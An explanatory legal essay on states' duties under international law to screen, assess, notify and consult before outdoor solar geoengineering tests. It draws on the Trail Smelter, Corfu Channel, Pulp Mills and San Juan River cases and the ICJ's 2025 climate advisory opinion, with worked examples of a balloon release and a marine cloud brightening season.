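# Duties to assess, notify and consult before outdoor geoengineering tests

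## Outdoor tests and the law that applies to them

Solar geoengineering, often called solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. The method that gets the most attention is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, high in the atmosphere. Marine cloud brightening would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them more reflective. Neither method removes carbon dioxide, so the cooling would last only as long as someone kept it going. Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Governance*, list side effects that would cross borders: damage to the ozone layer, shifts in regional rainfall, and harm to ecosystems, especially if the cooling stopped suddenly.

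Much of the research on these methods uses computer models to simulate a release and its effects. An outdoor test puts material or equipment into the open environment to answer questions that models and laboratory work cannot, such as whether a nozzle makes droplets of the right size, how quickly a plume of particles spreads and clumps, or how much a cloud brightens. The release is usually small and brief, whereas use for cooling would require releases large enough to change temperatures, continued for years. There is no sharp line between testing and use. A test of how the climate responds would have to be large and long enough for its effects to be detectable against normal variation in the weather, and a test on that scale would be hard to tell from use.

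The International Law Commission is the UN body of jurists charged with codifying and developing international law. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) limit the duty to prevent harm abroad to activities that threaten it "through their physical consequences". An outdoor test has some physical consequences, however slight, while a model run has none. The Commission gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The risk that it blows up is a physical consequence of keeping it, but the chance that somebody later fires the weapons in a war is not. That reasoning seems to exclude the common worry that a successful outdoor test makes eventual use of geoengineering more likely, though governments may have good political reasons to care about this.

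### Which rules bind which states

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that states follow and regard as law. A customary rule binds every state, with a narrow exception for any that persistently objected while the rule was forming. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. A state that has signed but not yet ratified has little obligation beyond not defeating the treaty's purpose. The United States signed but did not ratify the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental impact assessment across borders. If a test in the United States put Canada at risk, the United States would not have to follow the Espoo procedure, although Canada is a party, but it would still owe Canada whatever customary law requires.

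Rulings of the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, apply to outdoor tests less directly. A judgment binds only the states in the dispute, and an advisory opinion, which the Court gives when a United Nations body asks for one, is not binding. Lawyers still read both closely because the Court uses them to state what customary law already is, and customary law is binding. The most relevant opinion dates from 23 July 2025, and its full text is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The General Assembly had asked about greenhouse gases, not solar geoengineering, but the Court had to restate the customary duty to prevent environmental harm in general terms to answer. It also held that treaties and custom "establish independent obligations that do not necessarily overlap". A state that hosts a test therefore cannot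 answer a complaint under customary law by pointing out that no treaty mentions the test.

### Where the duty of prevention comes from

The customary duty of prevention requires states to take care that activities at home do not cause significant environmental harm abroad. It originated in a dispute over a Canadian company's zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. The same gas, released much higher up, is the usual candidate for stratospheric aerosol injection. In 1935 the two governments agreed to send the dispute to three arbitrators. In their final award, in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards' *Trail smelter case* (1941), the arbitrators noted that they knew of no international decision on air pollution, and they drew on United States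 Supreme Court decisions in similar disputes between American states. They concluded that a state may not use its territory, or let anyone else use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes, when the case is of serious consequence and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. They also put the smelter under a permanent regime of emission controls, after technical consultants had spent three growing seasons tracking the gas with ground recorders, balloons and aircraft.

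The Trail rule gives governments little guidance on what they must do before anything has gone wrong, because it deals with injury that somebody can already prove. *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), which was not about the environment, filled part of this gap. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, with serious loss of life. The International Court of Justice treated the mines as the work of "persons unknown" but held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's summary, the court concluded from circumstantial evidence that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge. Albania should therefore have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching warships. The extract in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania*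 (2016) gives the underlying principle that no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate another state's rights.

The word "knowingly" could let a government avoid responsibility by not looking for risks. The International Law Commission closed this loophole in 2001. Under its commentary, a state is answerable for risks that it knew of or should have known of, and it must keep taking measures to identify activities that carry such risks. The Commission also set a lower threshold for harm than the Trail arbitrators had. Harm must be more than detectable to count as significant, but it need not be serious or substantial.

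In its 2025 opinion, the Court traced the duty from Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel, through its later judgments of 2010 and 2015, to the present wording. Under that wording, a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities in its territory, or under its jurisdiction, that cause significant damage to the environment of another state.

### Due diligence

The duty to use "all the means at its disposal" is a standard of due diligence, which requires a government to act with care but not to guarantee a result. The Trail arbitrators had already quoted a Swiss case that shows the difference. The canton of Soleure wanted a neighbouring canton's shooting range closed because it endangered Soleure's territory. The Swiss Federal Court found that a demand to abolish all danger went too far, and allowed shooting to resume once the neighbour had completed its planned improvements, even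 though some risk remained.

The International Law Commission describes the care a state must take as that "expected of a good Government", meaning one with a legal system and with the staff and money to control and monitor what goes on in its territory. A state must take more care when the hazard is greater, and the Commission lists the operation's size, location, climate conditions and materials as factors to weigh. A large release into the stratosphere, where winds can carry particles across many borders, would call for more effort than a brief spray of sea salt close to a country's own shore. Wealthy states with developed institutions must take more care than poor ones, but poor states are not exempt. The standard also changes as science improves, so a procedure that was reasonable twenty years ago may fall short today.

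A state's usual domestic practice does not settle whether it has exercised due diligence either. The Commission recalls the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration between the United States and Britain, in which Britain defined due diligence as "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The tribunal thought this too narrow because it overlooked a state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. A government therefore cannot use its lack of a statute on solar geoengineering tests as a defence, and that lack may be part of its failure to exercise due diligence.

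Because the standard concerns conduct, a careless government may breach its duty even if the test turns out to be harmless. The Court confirmed in 2025 that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes harm. If the government was careful, it may have met its duty even though an unforeseeable accident caused damage abroad.

### Why the host state answers for private tests

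Universities and companies run tests, but the duty of prevention falls on the host state ("state of origin" in legal texts), the one under whose jurisdiction or control the test takes place. This pattern also goes back to Trail Smelter, where the arbitrators held Canada responsible in international law for the conduct of a privately owned smelter. Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage by treaty in 1935, but the arbitrators wrote that, apart from anything in the treaty, its government had a duty to see to it that the smelter's conduct conformed to international law.

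A state answers for its own failure to regulate a test run by a professor or a start-up. The Court explains in the United Nations text of the 2025 opinion that the question of attributing private conduct to the state does not arise. The state's duties apply even if it takes no part in running the test. Under the Commission's articles, it must require its own prior authorization for any activity that risks significant harm abroad, monitor the activity, and withdraw the authorization where necessary if the operator breaks its terms.

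Territory mainly determines which state is the host. SRM360's *Does International Law Prohibit SRM?* reports that the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico without permission in 2022. Under the Commission's approach, territorial jurisdiction prevails when two states could claim authority over an activity, so Mexico was the host, rather than the company's home country. The Mexican government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering, though SRM360 found it unclear whether a ban followed. On the high seas, which are no state's territory, the host is usually the state whose flag the ship flies. This matters for marine cloud brightening, which someone may well want to test from a ship.

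### The four steps

Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and International Law*, a 2018 overview by the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds, lists what customary law requires of a host state when an activity poses a risk of significant harm abroad. The state must require authorization, carry out an environmental impact assessment, notify potentially affected states and cooperate with them in good faith, inform the public, and plan for emergencies. For an office reviewing an application, these duties mainly amount to four steps, all taken before the test begins.

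1. Screen: check whether the test carries enough risk of significant harm to another state to need a full assessment.
2. Assess: if it does, study the likely effects on the environment, including those across the border.
3. Notify: tell the states that the test might harm what it involves and what the risks are.
4. Consult: discuss with those states, in good faith, how to prevent the harm or reduce the risk.

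The Court said in 2025 that due diligence only "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult. The duty exists where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and notification and consultation are necessary to work out the right preventive measures. For a small test, a state may therefore properly stop after screening, so the quality of that screening matters a great deal.

### Treaties and other instruments

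No treaty in force was written for solar geoengineering tests. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the main climate treaty, does not address solar geoengineering. Several other instruments cover some aspects of it.

| Instrument | Legal force | Parties | Bearing on a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary duty of prevention | Binding | All states | Source of the four steps |
| Espoo Convention (1991) | Binding on parties | About 45, mostly European, with Canada and the European Union; the United States signed but did not ratify | Detailed procedure for assessment across borders |
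| Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) | Binding on parties | Ruddigkeit and colleagues count 198 | Measures against harm from activities that modify the ozone layer |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Binding on parties, but its 2010 decision on geoengineering is not | 196; the United States signed but did not ratify | The decision urges restraint and excepts small-scale scientific research |
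| ENMOD, the convention on hostile environmental modification (1977) | Binding on parties | 78, including the United States and China | Bans hostile use only |
| 2013 amendment to the London Protocol on ocean dumping | Not in force | SRM360 counts 9 of the 38 ratifications it needs; the United States is outside the Protocol | Covers ocean fertilisation; states are considering whether to add marine cloud brightening |
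| International Law Commission's draft articles (2001) | Not binding | None | Fullest written statement of the duty of prevention |
| Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice (2025) | Not binding | None | Restates the customary duty |

The 2010 biodiversity decision is not binding, but an affected state could reasonably cite it against a host state that had ignored it. The Court held in 2025 that decisions by the parties to a climate treaty can help to show what due diligence requires, and can sometimes serve as evidence of custom. The biodiversity decision comes from a different treaty, but the Court drew its standards from both binding and non-binding norms.

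Scholars disagree about how well this patchwork of law governs geoengineering. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, describes a field in which governance lags behind. Ruddigkeit and colleagues argue that existing treaties already cover most of the harms solar geoengineering might do, and that the law lacks coordination and enforcement rather than having the "gaps" usually described. Their argument is persuasive for planetary-scale use, which is what they set out to map, but less so for tests. Most of these treaties apply because of their subject matter, such as ozone or biodiversity, and a release of a few kilograms may have no measurable effect on either. For most tests, that leaves the customary duty, along with the Espoo Convention where it applies.

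The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports researchers' finding that international law weighs against solar geoengineering, but SRM360 concludes that no existing rule outright prohibits research, outdoor tests or use. Under the Commission's articles, an affected state can insist that the host state take the preventive steps now without first choosing between these positions, and it can still argue later that the activity was unlawful from the start.

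## Screening a test for risk to other states

Screening determines whether a test needs a full environmental impact assessment (EIA). Two International Court of Justice judgments about rivers set the standard for it. In 2010 the Court held that a state must assess industrial projects that risk significant harm to a neighbour. In 2015 it extended this duty to other activities and explained how a state must first find out whether the duty applies.

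### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, describe plans for two mills on the Uruguayan bank, near Fray Bentos and opposite the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. Work on the first began in November 2005, but its Spanish backers abandoned it less than a year later. A Finnish company built the second a few kilometres downstream. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, calls it one of the largest pulp mills in the world. It has turned wood chips into pulp since November 2007.

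Argentina sued Uruguay in the International Court of Justice under a 1975 treaty by which the two countries manage the River Uruguay together. In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the court found that Uruguay had broken the treaty's procedure by issuing the first environmental permits for the mills without telling the joint river commission. It did not find that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution.

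The Court looked beyond the treaty to general international law to decide what the duty to prevent pollution involved. *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (Donoghue, 2015), written in the later case, quotes the Court's statement that an EIA "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where a proposed industrial activity might have a significant adverse impact across a border, especially on a shared resource such as a river. The Court added that a state planning works liable to affect the river or its water could not claim to have exercised due diligence if it had not assessed the works' potential effects.

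The Court left each state to decide what an EIA must contain, either in its legislation or in the project's permit process, taking into account the project's nature and size, its likely harm to the environment and the need for due diligence in the study itself. It required the EIA to come before the project, and monitoring to continue, where necessary, throughout the project's life. The Court was not convinced by Argentina's argument that Uruguay had chosen the site without assessing alternatives. Argentina also complained that Uruguay had not consulted the people affected, but the Court found no legal duty to do so in the instruments Argentina relied on, and noted that Uruguay had consulted them anyway.

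The 2010 judgment left two doubts for a government office reviewing an outdoor test. The Court had referred only to industrial activities, and few people would call a research flight industrial. It was also interpreting a treaty between two countries, so a state without such a treaty could question whether the rule bound it.

### From industry to any activity

The case that removed these doubts concerned the San Juan River, which runs from Lake Nicaragua to the Caribbean Sea. Near the coast it splits into the Colorado River, which carries about 90 per cent of the water through Costa Rica, and the Lower San Juan, which belongs to Nicaragua although its right bank is Costa Rican. In October 2010 Nicaragua began dredging the Lower San Juan to make it easier to navigate, and in December Costa Rica began building a road along its side of the river. Each government accused the other of failing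 to carry out a proper EIA.

In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice decided both disputes together. It held that the principle behind the 2010 statement "applies generally to proposed activities" that may have a significant adverse impact across a border, and this wording does not exempt research.

They also said that before a state embarks on an activity with "the potential adversely to affect the environment of another State", it must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm. If it finds such a risk, it must carry out an EIA, which may lead to a duty to notify.

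| What the host state knows | What it must do next |
|---|---|
| The activity could adversely affect another state's environment | Find out, before starting, whether there is a risk of significant harm |
| There is a risk of significant harm | Carry out an EIA before starting |
| The EIA confirms the risk, and notice and consultation are necessary to choose preventive measures | Notify the other state and consult it in good faith |

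The threshold for having to screen an activity is therefore lower than for having to carry out an EIA. The Court did not prescribe how states must screen, but it accepted a preliminary assessment as one way, so long as the state makes "an objective evaluation of all the relevant circumstances".

### The dredging, which needed no assessment

Costa Rica feared that the dredging would draw water away from the Colorado River and so damage the Humedal Caribe Noreste, a Costa Rican wetland. The wetland is listed under the Ramsar Convention, a 1971 treaty that protects wetlands of international importance. Nicaragua had also cut channels through Costa Rican soil, but the Court had already treated those as violations of sovereignty, so it considered only the dredging of the Lower San Juan on the question of an EIA.

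In 2006 Nicaragua studied how the dredging would affect its own environment, and also concluded that the Colorado's flow would not change significantly. Experts for both countries later agreed about the flow. On the evidence as a whole, the Court found that the programme planned in 2006 posed no risk of significant harm to the Colorado or the wetland. Nicaragua therefore did not have to carry out an EIA, so it did not have to notify or consult Costa Rica either.

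The Court cited a figure for the diverted water only later in the judgment, when it turned from risk to actual harm. Nicaragua estimated that the dredging had diverted less than 2 per cent of the water flowing into the Colorado, and Costa Rica did not suggest a higher figure. Costa Rica's main expert said there was no evidence of a significant effect on the river's flow. The Colorado did run lower between January 2011 and October 2014, but rainfall was relatively low, and the Court did not accept that the dredging was the cause.

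John Dugard, whom Costa Rica had appointed as judge ad hoc because nobody of its nationality sat on the Court, thought that the Court had relied on hindsight. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, Dugard (2015) found that the Nicaraguan environment ministry's terms of reference for the 2006 study did not ask about effects across the border, and that the study mentioned only Nicaragua's own protected wetland. In 2011 an advisory mission under the Ramsar Convention reported that changes to the river from dredging would alter the wetlands of both countries, and that studies should come first. Nicaragua dismissed this report as a draft that the convention's secretariat had never finalised.

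Dugard also pointed out that Nicaragua had scaled the programme down since 2006. Experts who testified in 2015 were partly describing a smaller project than the one Nicaragua had planned, and Costa Rica's expert had softened his criticism for that reason. Dugard thought the Court should have asked what risk the original plan posed at the time. He considered that risk smaller and less obvious than the road's, but still enough to require an EIA covering Costa Rica as well as Nicaragua.

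His criticism is persuasive on the wetland but weaker on the Colorado's flow, which Nicaragua had at least considered in advance. He agreed with the Court that Costa Rica, which had appointed him, had broken the law over its road, so he was not simply siding with that government. A host state would be unwise to treat the dredging case as permission to study only its own territory and hope that experts will vindicate it years later.

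### The road, which did

Costa Rica's road is nearly 160 kilometres long, and 108.2 kilometres of it follow the San Juan River. At the hearings, Costa Rica's lawyers said that the government had made a preliminary assessment when it decided to build and concluded that there was no risk of significant harm. They stressed that the works were modest, the road was not a highway, part of it followed existing tracks, and the only possible problem was some extra sediment in a river that already carried a lot of it.

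The International Court of Justice could have accepted a preliminary assessment of this kind, but Costa Rica produced no evidence that it had made one. The judges therefore evaluated the risk themselves, as it stood at the end of 2010, when work began. They noted the following facts:

- About half of the stretch along the river was completely new construction.
- About half of that stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, nearly 18 kilometres lay within 50 metres, and in places the road came within 5 metres of the water.
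- Much of the road crossed slopes, and almost a quarter of it ran through land that had been forest, so that rain could wash more soil into the river.
- Hurricanes, tropical storms and earthquakes could make the erosion worse.
- The road passed through one protected wetland in Costa Rica and close to another in Nicaragua.

The Court concluded that the road posed a risk of significant harm to Nicaragua and that Costa Rica should have carried out an environmental impact assessment before starting construction.

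Costa Rica also argued that it had declared a state of emergency over the border dispute and that its domestic law exempted emergency works from assessment. The Court replied that a state's freedom to decide what an EIA contains does not let it decide whether international law requires one. It also doubted that there was an emergency, because construction was going to take several years, the road reached only part of the area that Costa Rica said it might have to evacuate, and the government issued its emergency decree on 21 February 2011, after work had begun. The Court left open whether a real emergency could ever excuse a state from the duty. A government that cited a climate emergency to skip an EIA for a solar geoengineering test would therefore be relying on an exemption that the Court has never recognised, and its claim would be weak if the research programme lasted several years.

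Costa Rica's other defence was that it had studied the road's effects. It produced a management plan in April 2012, an "Environmental Diagnostic Assessment" in November 2013 and a follow-up in January 2015. These studies described damage that the finished stretches had already done and suggested how to reduce it. They did not evaluate the risk of future harm, and the Court held that they could not replace an EIA carried out beforehand. The judges unanimously found that Costa Rica had breached its obligation to carry one out.

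The Court based this finding on general international law alone, which settles the doubt about whether the 2010 rule depended on a treaty. It rejected Nicaragua's further argument under the Convention on Biological Diversity because the relevant article does not itself require a state to carry out an EIA before a potentially harmful activity.

Nicaragua then failed to prove that the road had harmed it. According to the International Court of Justice's *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), a press release on the judgment, sediment from the road made up at most 2 per cent of the river's total load. The load varies so much naturally that the Court could not infer significant harm from this share. The road and the dredging both turned out to have small effects, of about 2 per cent or less, yet only the road had needed an EIA. An office screening a test cannot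 use 2 per cent, or any other share, from this case as a safe limit, because the Court required an EIA for the road based on what a careful government could have foreseen in 2010.

### What counts as a risk of significant harm

The Court did not define "risk" or "significant". The fullest definitions are in Articles 1 and 2 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention. The articles do not bind states, but the Court's rule on notice closely resembles them, and a host state would struggle to justify a looser standard.

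The Commission defines the two ideas together, because the threshold depends on both how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. A high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm both meet the threshold, but a very low probability of merely significant harm does not. The Commission did not further divide the spectrum between these cases.

The Commission gave no figures or formula for the "combined effect" of probability and harm, but multiplying the two gives a rough guide. Suppose a test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining crops worth 10 million dollars in a neighbouring country. The expected loss is 10,000 dollars, and the Commission would probably regard the risk as too remote to count. If the test had the same chance of causing a disaster costing 10 billion dollars, the expected loss would be 10 million dollars, and the test would very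 probably need an EIA.

For harm to be "significant", the Commission requires a real detrimental effect on something such as human health, industry, property, agriculture or the environment in another state. The effect must be measurable by factual and objective standards. A trace of sulphur that a sensitive instrument detects across the border is not significant harm unless it damages something. The Commission treats the small effects that states constantly have on each other as tolerable. It also accepts that judgements of significance involve values and change over time, since people may come to prize a resource that they once thought unimportant.

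The states need not share a border. Harm to another country's ship or platform on the high seas also counts, which matters for a spray test at sea. But the definition covers only places under a state's jurisdiction or control, so it excludes damage to the open ocean itself. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which Donoghue quotes, also makes states responsible for damage to areas beyond national jurisdiction.

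Risk is also objective, so an operator who underestimated a danger, or never thought of it, has still created a risk. But harm that no properly informed observer could have foreseen at the time does not show that there was a risk. This supports Dugard's criticism of the dredging decision, because it implies that the later absence of harm cannot disprove an earlier risk either.

An activity that was safe at first can become risky. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and adds that new scientific knowledge can reveal a weakness in a structure or material. A screening decision for a long series of tests may therefore become outdated before the series ends.

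### Nature, magnitude and context

Some members of the public and some officials would prefer a list of activities that always need an EIA. The Commission considered annexing one to its articles but decided against it, because any list would be incomplete and would soon fall behind technology. The Commission thought that, except for a few extremely hazardous activities, the risk depends mainly on the particular application, its setting and how the operator carries it out.

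The Court reasoned about the road in the same way. It said it would consider "the nature and magnitude of the project and the context". Its facts fit these three headings fairly easily, though the Court did not sort them that way.

Nature means what the activity does physically and how harm could reach another state. Builders cut into slopes and cleared forest, and rain washed the loose soil downhill into a river belonging to Nicaragua. For an outdoor test, the equivalent questions are what material the operator releases and at what height, what it does to air, clouds or living things, and where the wind will take it.

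Magnitude means how much of the activity the operator carries out, over what area and for how long. In the dispute over Costa Rica's road along the San Juan River, the International Court of Justice considered the road as a whole. It did not accept Costa Rica's description of the works as modest, even though some sections only improved existing tracks. A host state should probably also assess a series of releases under one research plan as a whole. Otherwise an operator could avoid an environmental impact assessment by applying for a separate permit for each flight.

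Context means the place and its conditions, including how close the affected state is, how sensitive its environment is and what could go wrong locally. The Court held that the protected wetlands heightened the risk because they showed that the surroundings were particularly sensitive. William Sheate, an expert witness for Nicaragua, argued that a Ramsar listing should be enough on its own to require an EIA. The Court did not adopt that position, and the dredging case counts against it because the Court required no EIA there even though Costa Rica's wetland was also listed.

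The three factors have to be judged together, because they do not produce a score. A small release of a very toxic substance can be riskier than a large release of sea salt, and a release that is harmless over an empty ocean may cause harm upwind of a farming district in a dry year.

### When a state never assesses

The road case exposed a weakness in the Court's sequence of duties. A state has to notify its neighbour if its EIA confirms a risk of significant harm. Costa Rica had not carried out an EIA, so the Court declined to examine whether it should also have notified and consulted Nicaragua under general international law.

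The result is odd because the Court had just found that the road carried a risk of significant harm. It might have said that Costa Rica would have had to give notice if it had carried out the required EIA. One possible explanation is that notice is due only where it is needed to work out preventive measures, and without an EIA nobody could tell which measures were in question. But Costa Rica caused that uncertainty by not carrying out the EIA.

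The loophole is limited. Costa Rica avoided a second finding against it, but the Court still found that it had breached its duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment (EIA). The Court also said that Costa Rica would have to consult Nicaragua in good faith on future works if circumstances required. The loophole does more harm to the affected state, which may not learn about a project until construction begins or, in the case of a test, until the balloon is in the air.

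Donoghue objected to the rule itself because she did not think that state practice supported one so specific. She noted that Nicaragua had argued that the duty to notify arises only after an EIA indicates that significant harm is likely, while Costa Rica had suggested that a state may have to give notice before it begins the EIA. The Court adopted a version close to Nicaragua's without giving reasons. Each government was accusing the other of failing to notify, so neither had any incentive to show the Court evidence that no such duty existed.

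She also gave a practical reason for earlier notice. Only Nicaragua could take samples from the San Juan River or allow Costa Rica to take them, so Costa Rica could hardly have assessed the effect on the river without first asking Nicaragua for help. The same could happen with an outdoor test, since the affected state may hold the rainfall records, crop calendars or wildlife surveys the host state needs to judge the risk. Under the Espoo Convention, notice comes before the EIA for this kind of reason. Donoghue therefore read the judgment as leaving room for earlier notice where due diligence calls for it, and for consultation on other matters, such as how sensitive the neighbour's environment is.

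Donoghue's reading is safer for a host state to follow. The Court said when notice is due but did not rule out a duty to notify in other cases. A government loses little by writing to its neighbour early, and Donoghue was clear that the neighbour gains no veto.

Donoghue and Dugard disagreed about where the duty to assess comes from. Donoghue doubted that custom contains a separate rule requiring an EIA. She saw only the general duty of due diligence, although she thought a state "would be hard pressed to explain" going ahead with a risky project without assessing it. Dugard thought the EIA was a separate obligation. He pointed to several treaties, to the Commission's count of some 70 developing countries with EIA legislation, and to a 2011 advisory opinion in which the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called the duty customary. He worried that if the duty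 is only an aspect of due diligence, a state can wait to see whether harm occurs and then argue that it never needed to be diligent. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, traces ambiguity on this point from the 2010 judgment into the 2015 one.

Donoghue's account does not really permit the tactic that Dugard feared. She accepted that a state can be in breach without causing damage, and gave the missing EIA for the road as an example. The disagreement matters more for what kind of study a state must do. On Donoghue's view, a government might satisfy the law with some other careful study that it does not call an EIA, while on Dugard's it needs an EIA that examines possible harm in the other state. A government that carries out a proper EIA whenever its screening finds a risk will satisfy both views.

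### A one-kilogram balloon release

Suppose a university asks for permission to release one kilogram of fine mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up, to measure how the plume spreads. The nature of the test gives some reason to check whether it could harm other states. It would put reflective particles into the stratosphere, some kinds of particle can affect ozone, and the wind at that height may well carry the dust over another country.

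The test's small magnitude removes most of the concern. A kilogram of ordinary mineral dust, spread through a growing plume, is far too little to measurably affect sunlight, ozone or health in another state. The dust might cross a border, but it would not cause significant harm there. Context hardly changes this, because the dust thins out over a vast area and does not collect in any one wetland or valley.

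The balloon and its instruments may deserve more attention than the dust they release, because they can weigh much more and have to come down somewhere. A collision with an airliner would be a disaster, and the Commission's definition includes low probabilities of disastrous harm. The host state should check that the operator has cleared the flight with air traffic control, can track the balloon, and has a plan for bringing it down away from people. With those precautions, the chance of an accident should be very small.

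So the host state would not need a full EIA. It could even argue that so small a release lacks the potential to affect another state's environment, and that it therefore had no duty to screen the test. Relying on this argument would be careless, because Costa Rica told the Court that it had made a preliminary assessment but had no evidence of one. A written record of a page or two, dated before the launch, would be enough. It would state the material and amount, the height, the likely drift, the states beneath it, what might go wrong and why the official concluded that there was no risk of significant harm.

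An office should not screen by weight alone, because one kilogram of a highly toxic or radioactive substance would need a much closer look.

### A season of releases near a border

Now suppose a research group wants to spray sea salt into low clouds every day for three months, from a coastal station 20 kilometres upwind of another country. Distance matters more here than for the balloon, because the effects are likely to be strongest close to the station.

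The test is meant to change the clouds, which may drift over the border within an hour or two. Clouds with smaller droplets reflect more sunlight but may also produce less drizzle. Some of the salt will come down on land. The host state should consider all 90 days together, because losing a season's drizzle might matter to a farmer even though losing one day's would not. It should also find out what lies downwind. Rain-fed crops, an already low reservoir or a protected wetland would raise the risk, as would spraying in the growing season.

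On these facts a full EIA looks necessary unless the host state already has good evidence that the effects fade before they reach the border. The host state's duty to assess does not depend on proof of harm, so it is not enough for the group to reply that nobody has shown that cloud brightening reduces rainfall in the next country. Costa Rica had to assess its road even though Nicaragua did not prove that the road did significant damage.

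The dredging case is the group's best precedent. Nicaragua ran a long dredging programme in a border river opposite a protected wetland, and the Court still found no risk of significant harm, so a long programme near a border does not by itself make an EIA compulsory. However, Nicaragua had a study from before the work began of the main concern, the flow of the Colorado, and Costa Rica's own experts came to agree with it. The research group would need similar evidence, such as measurements from shorter trials or model runs showing that any change in rainfall across the border would be too small to measure. If specialists disagree about those results, the host state should carry out the EIA, because it cannot count on the expert agreement that helped Nicaragua.

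Whatever the host state decides, it should tie the decision to the programme as the group described it. Nicaragua promised the Court that it would carry out a new study, including of cross-border harm, before substantially expanding the dredging. A permit for the spraying could contain a similar condition, requiring new screening if the group wanted to add a fourth month or a second station, or use a stronger spray.

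## When the climate itself is at risk

A release into the stratosphere may have no obvious affected state, whereas in the San Juan River dispute any soil that washed off Costa Rica's road ended up in Nicaragua's water. Stratospheric winds carry fine particles around the globe within weeks, and a release large enough to do harm might thin the ozone layer or shift rainfall on another continent. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles are poorly suited to this kind of harm because they cover damage only in places under some state's jurisdiction or control.

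### A duty towards the climate system

In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that the duty of prevention also covers the climate system, which states must protect for present and future generations. The Court described the climate system as a resource shared by all states. A state hosting a test would now struggle to answer a complaint about the global atmosphere by arguing that no particular neighbour was at risk.

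The Court judges risk by combining probability and severity, as the Commission did in 2001. The Court added that states must consider long-term risks as well as immediate ones.

The Court went furthest beyond the river cases in its treatment of small contributions. Climate change results from every state's emissions, and nobody can trace a given flood to a given power station. The Court held that a risk of significant harm can exist even when any one state's share is difficult to identify. States must assess the "possible cumulative effects" of their own acts and of planned activities under their jurisdiction, and an emission that is insignificant on its own can still trigger the duty.

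A host state that finds a one-kilogram release of dust harmless must now also ask what other releases it expects. Even if its universities and companies planned a thousand such releases in a year, the total would be one tonne, which is far too little to alter the climate. Material from old tests also does not build up the way carbon dioxide does. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so each year's emissions add to a total that already does harm, while particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two and sea salt leaves low clouds within days. The combined effect of tests would need attention if they became much larger or far more numerous, or if several countries ran large ones in the same season.

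### What the Court said only about greenhouse gases

In some passages the Court answered only the General Assembly's question about greenhouse gases, while in others it first restated the general law. Only the general statements help an office reviewing a test, because a test emits almost no greenhouse gas. A research aircraft that burns five tonnes of fuel emits about 16 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while people emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year.

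| Subject and paragraphs | General statement | Statement about greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (274–279) | Combine probability and severity, and count cumulative effects | Accumulated emissions are already causing significant harm |
| Regulation (281–282) | Set up laws, procedures and enforcement | Make deep, rapid and sustained emission cuts |
| Science and technology (283–286) | Seek the information needed to judge harm; use risky technologies with caution | Treat the reports of the UN's climate science panel as the best available science |
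| Precaution (293–294) | Do not disregard plausible indications of risk | None |
| Assessment (295–298) | Assess risks to the environment | Carry out an environmental impact assessment (EIA) for "particularly significant" individual activities that add to emissions |
| Notice and consultation (299) | Required where there is a risk of significant harm and talks are necessary to choose preventive measures | Especially warranted for policy changes on resources linked to emissions |

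The Court used the phrase "particularly significant" to distinguish among greenhouse gas emitters. Because almost every economic activity emits some greenhouse gas, it accepted that states could cover many emitters through general procedures, and thought it important that they carry out an EIA for the most significant individual projects. For other risks it kept the ordinary threshold of significant harm, so an operator could not rule out an EIA for a balloon flight just by arguing that the flight is not particularly significant. The reason for allowing general procedures also does not apply to outdoor tests, because a government receives few applications for them and can examine each one.

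Opponents of testing may find more use in the Court's remark that an EIA for an individual project may have to cover its downstream effects. For an oil field, these would presumably include the emissions from burning the oil. By analogy, the downstream effect of a test would be the later use of solar geoengineering. The analogy is weak for a single test, because the test yields data and using that data to cool the climate would require a separate decision. It is stronger where a government has already approved a staged programme, because the later, larger releases are then planned activities and the state has to assess their cumulative effects anyway.

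The Court also thought notice and consultation "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts against climate harm. A critic could argue that a national geoengineering programme has this effect because it weakens other countries' resolve to cut emissions. One small test would hardly do so, and the duties still depend on a risk of significant harm. If a test did put the climate system at risk, it might affect every state, which would make it hard to decide whom to notify.

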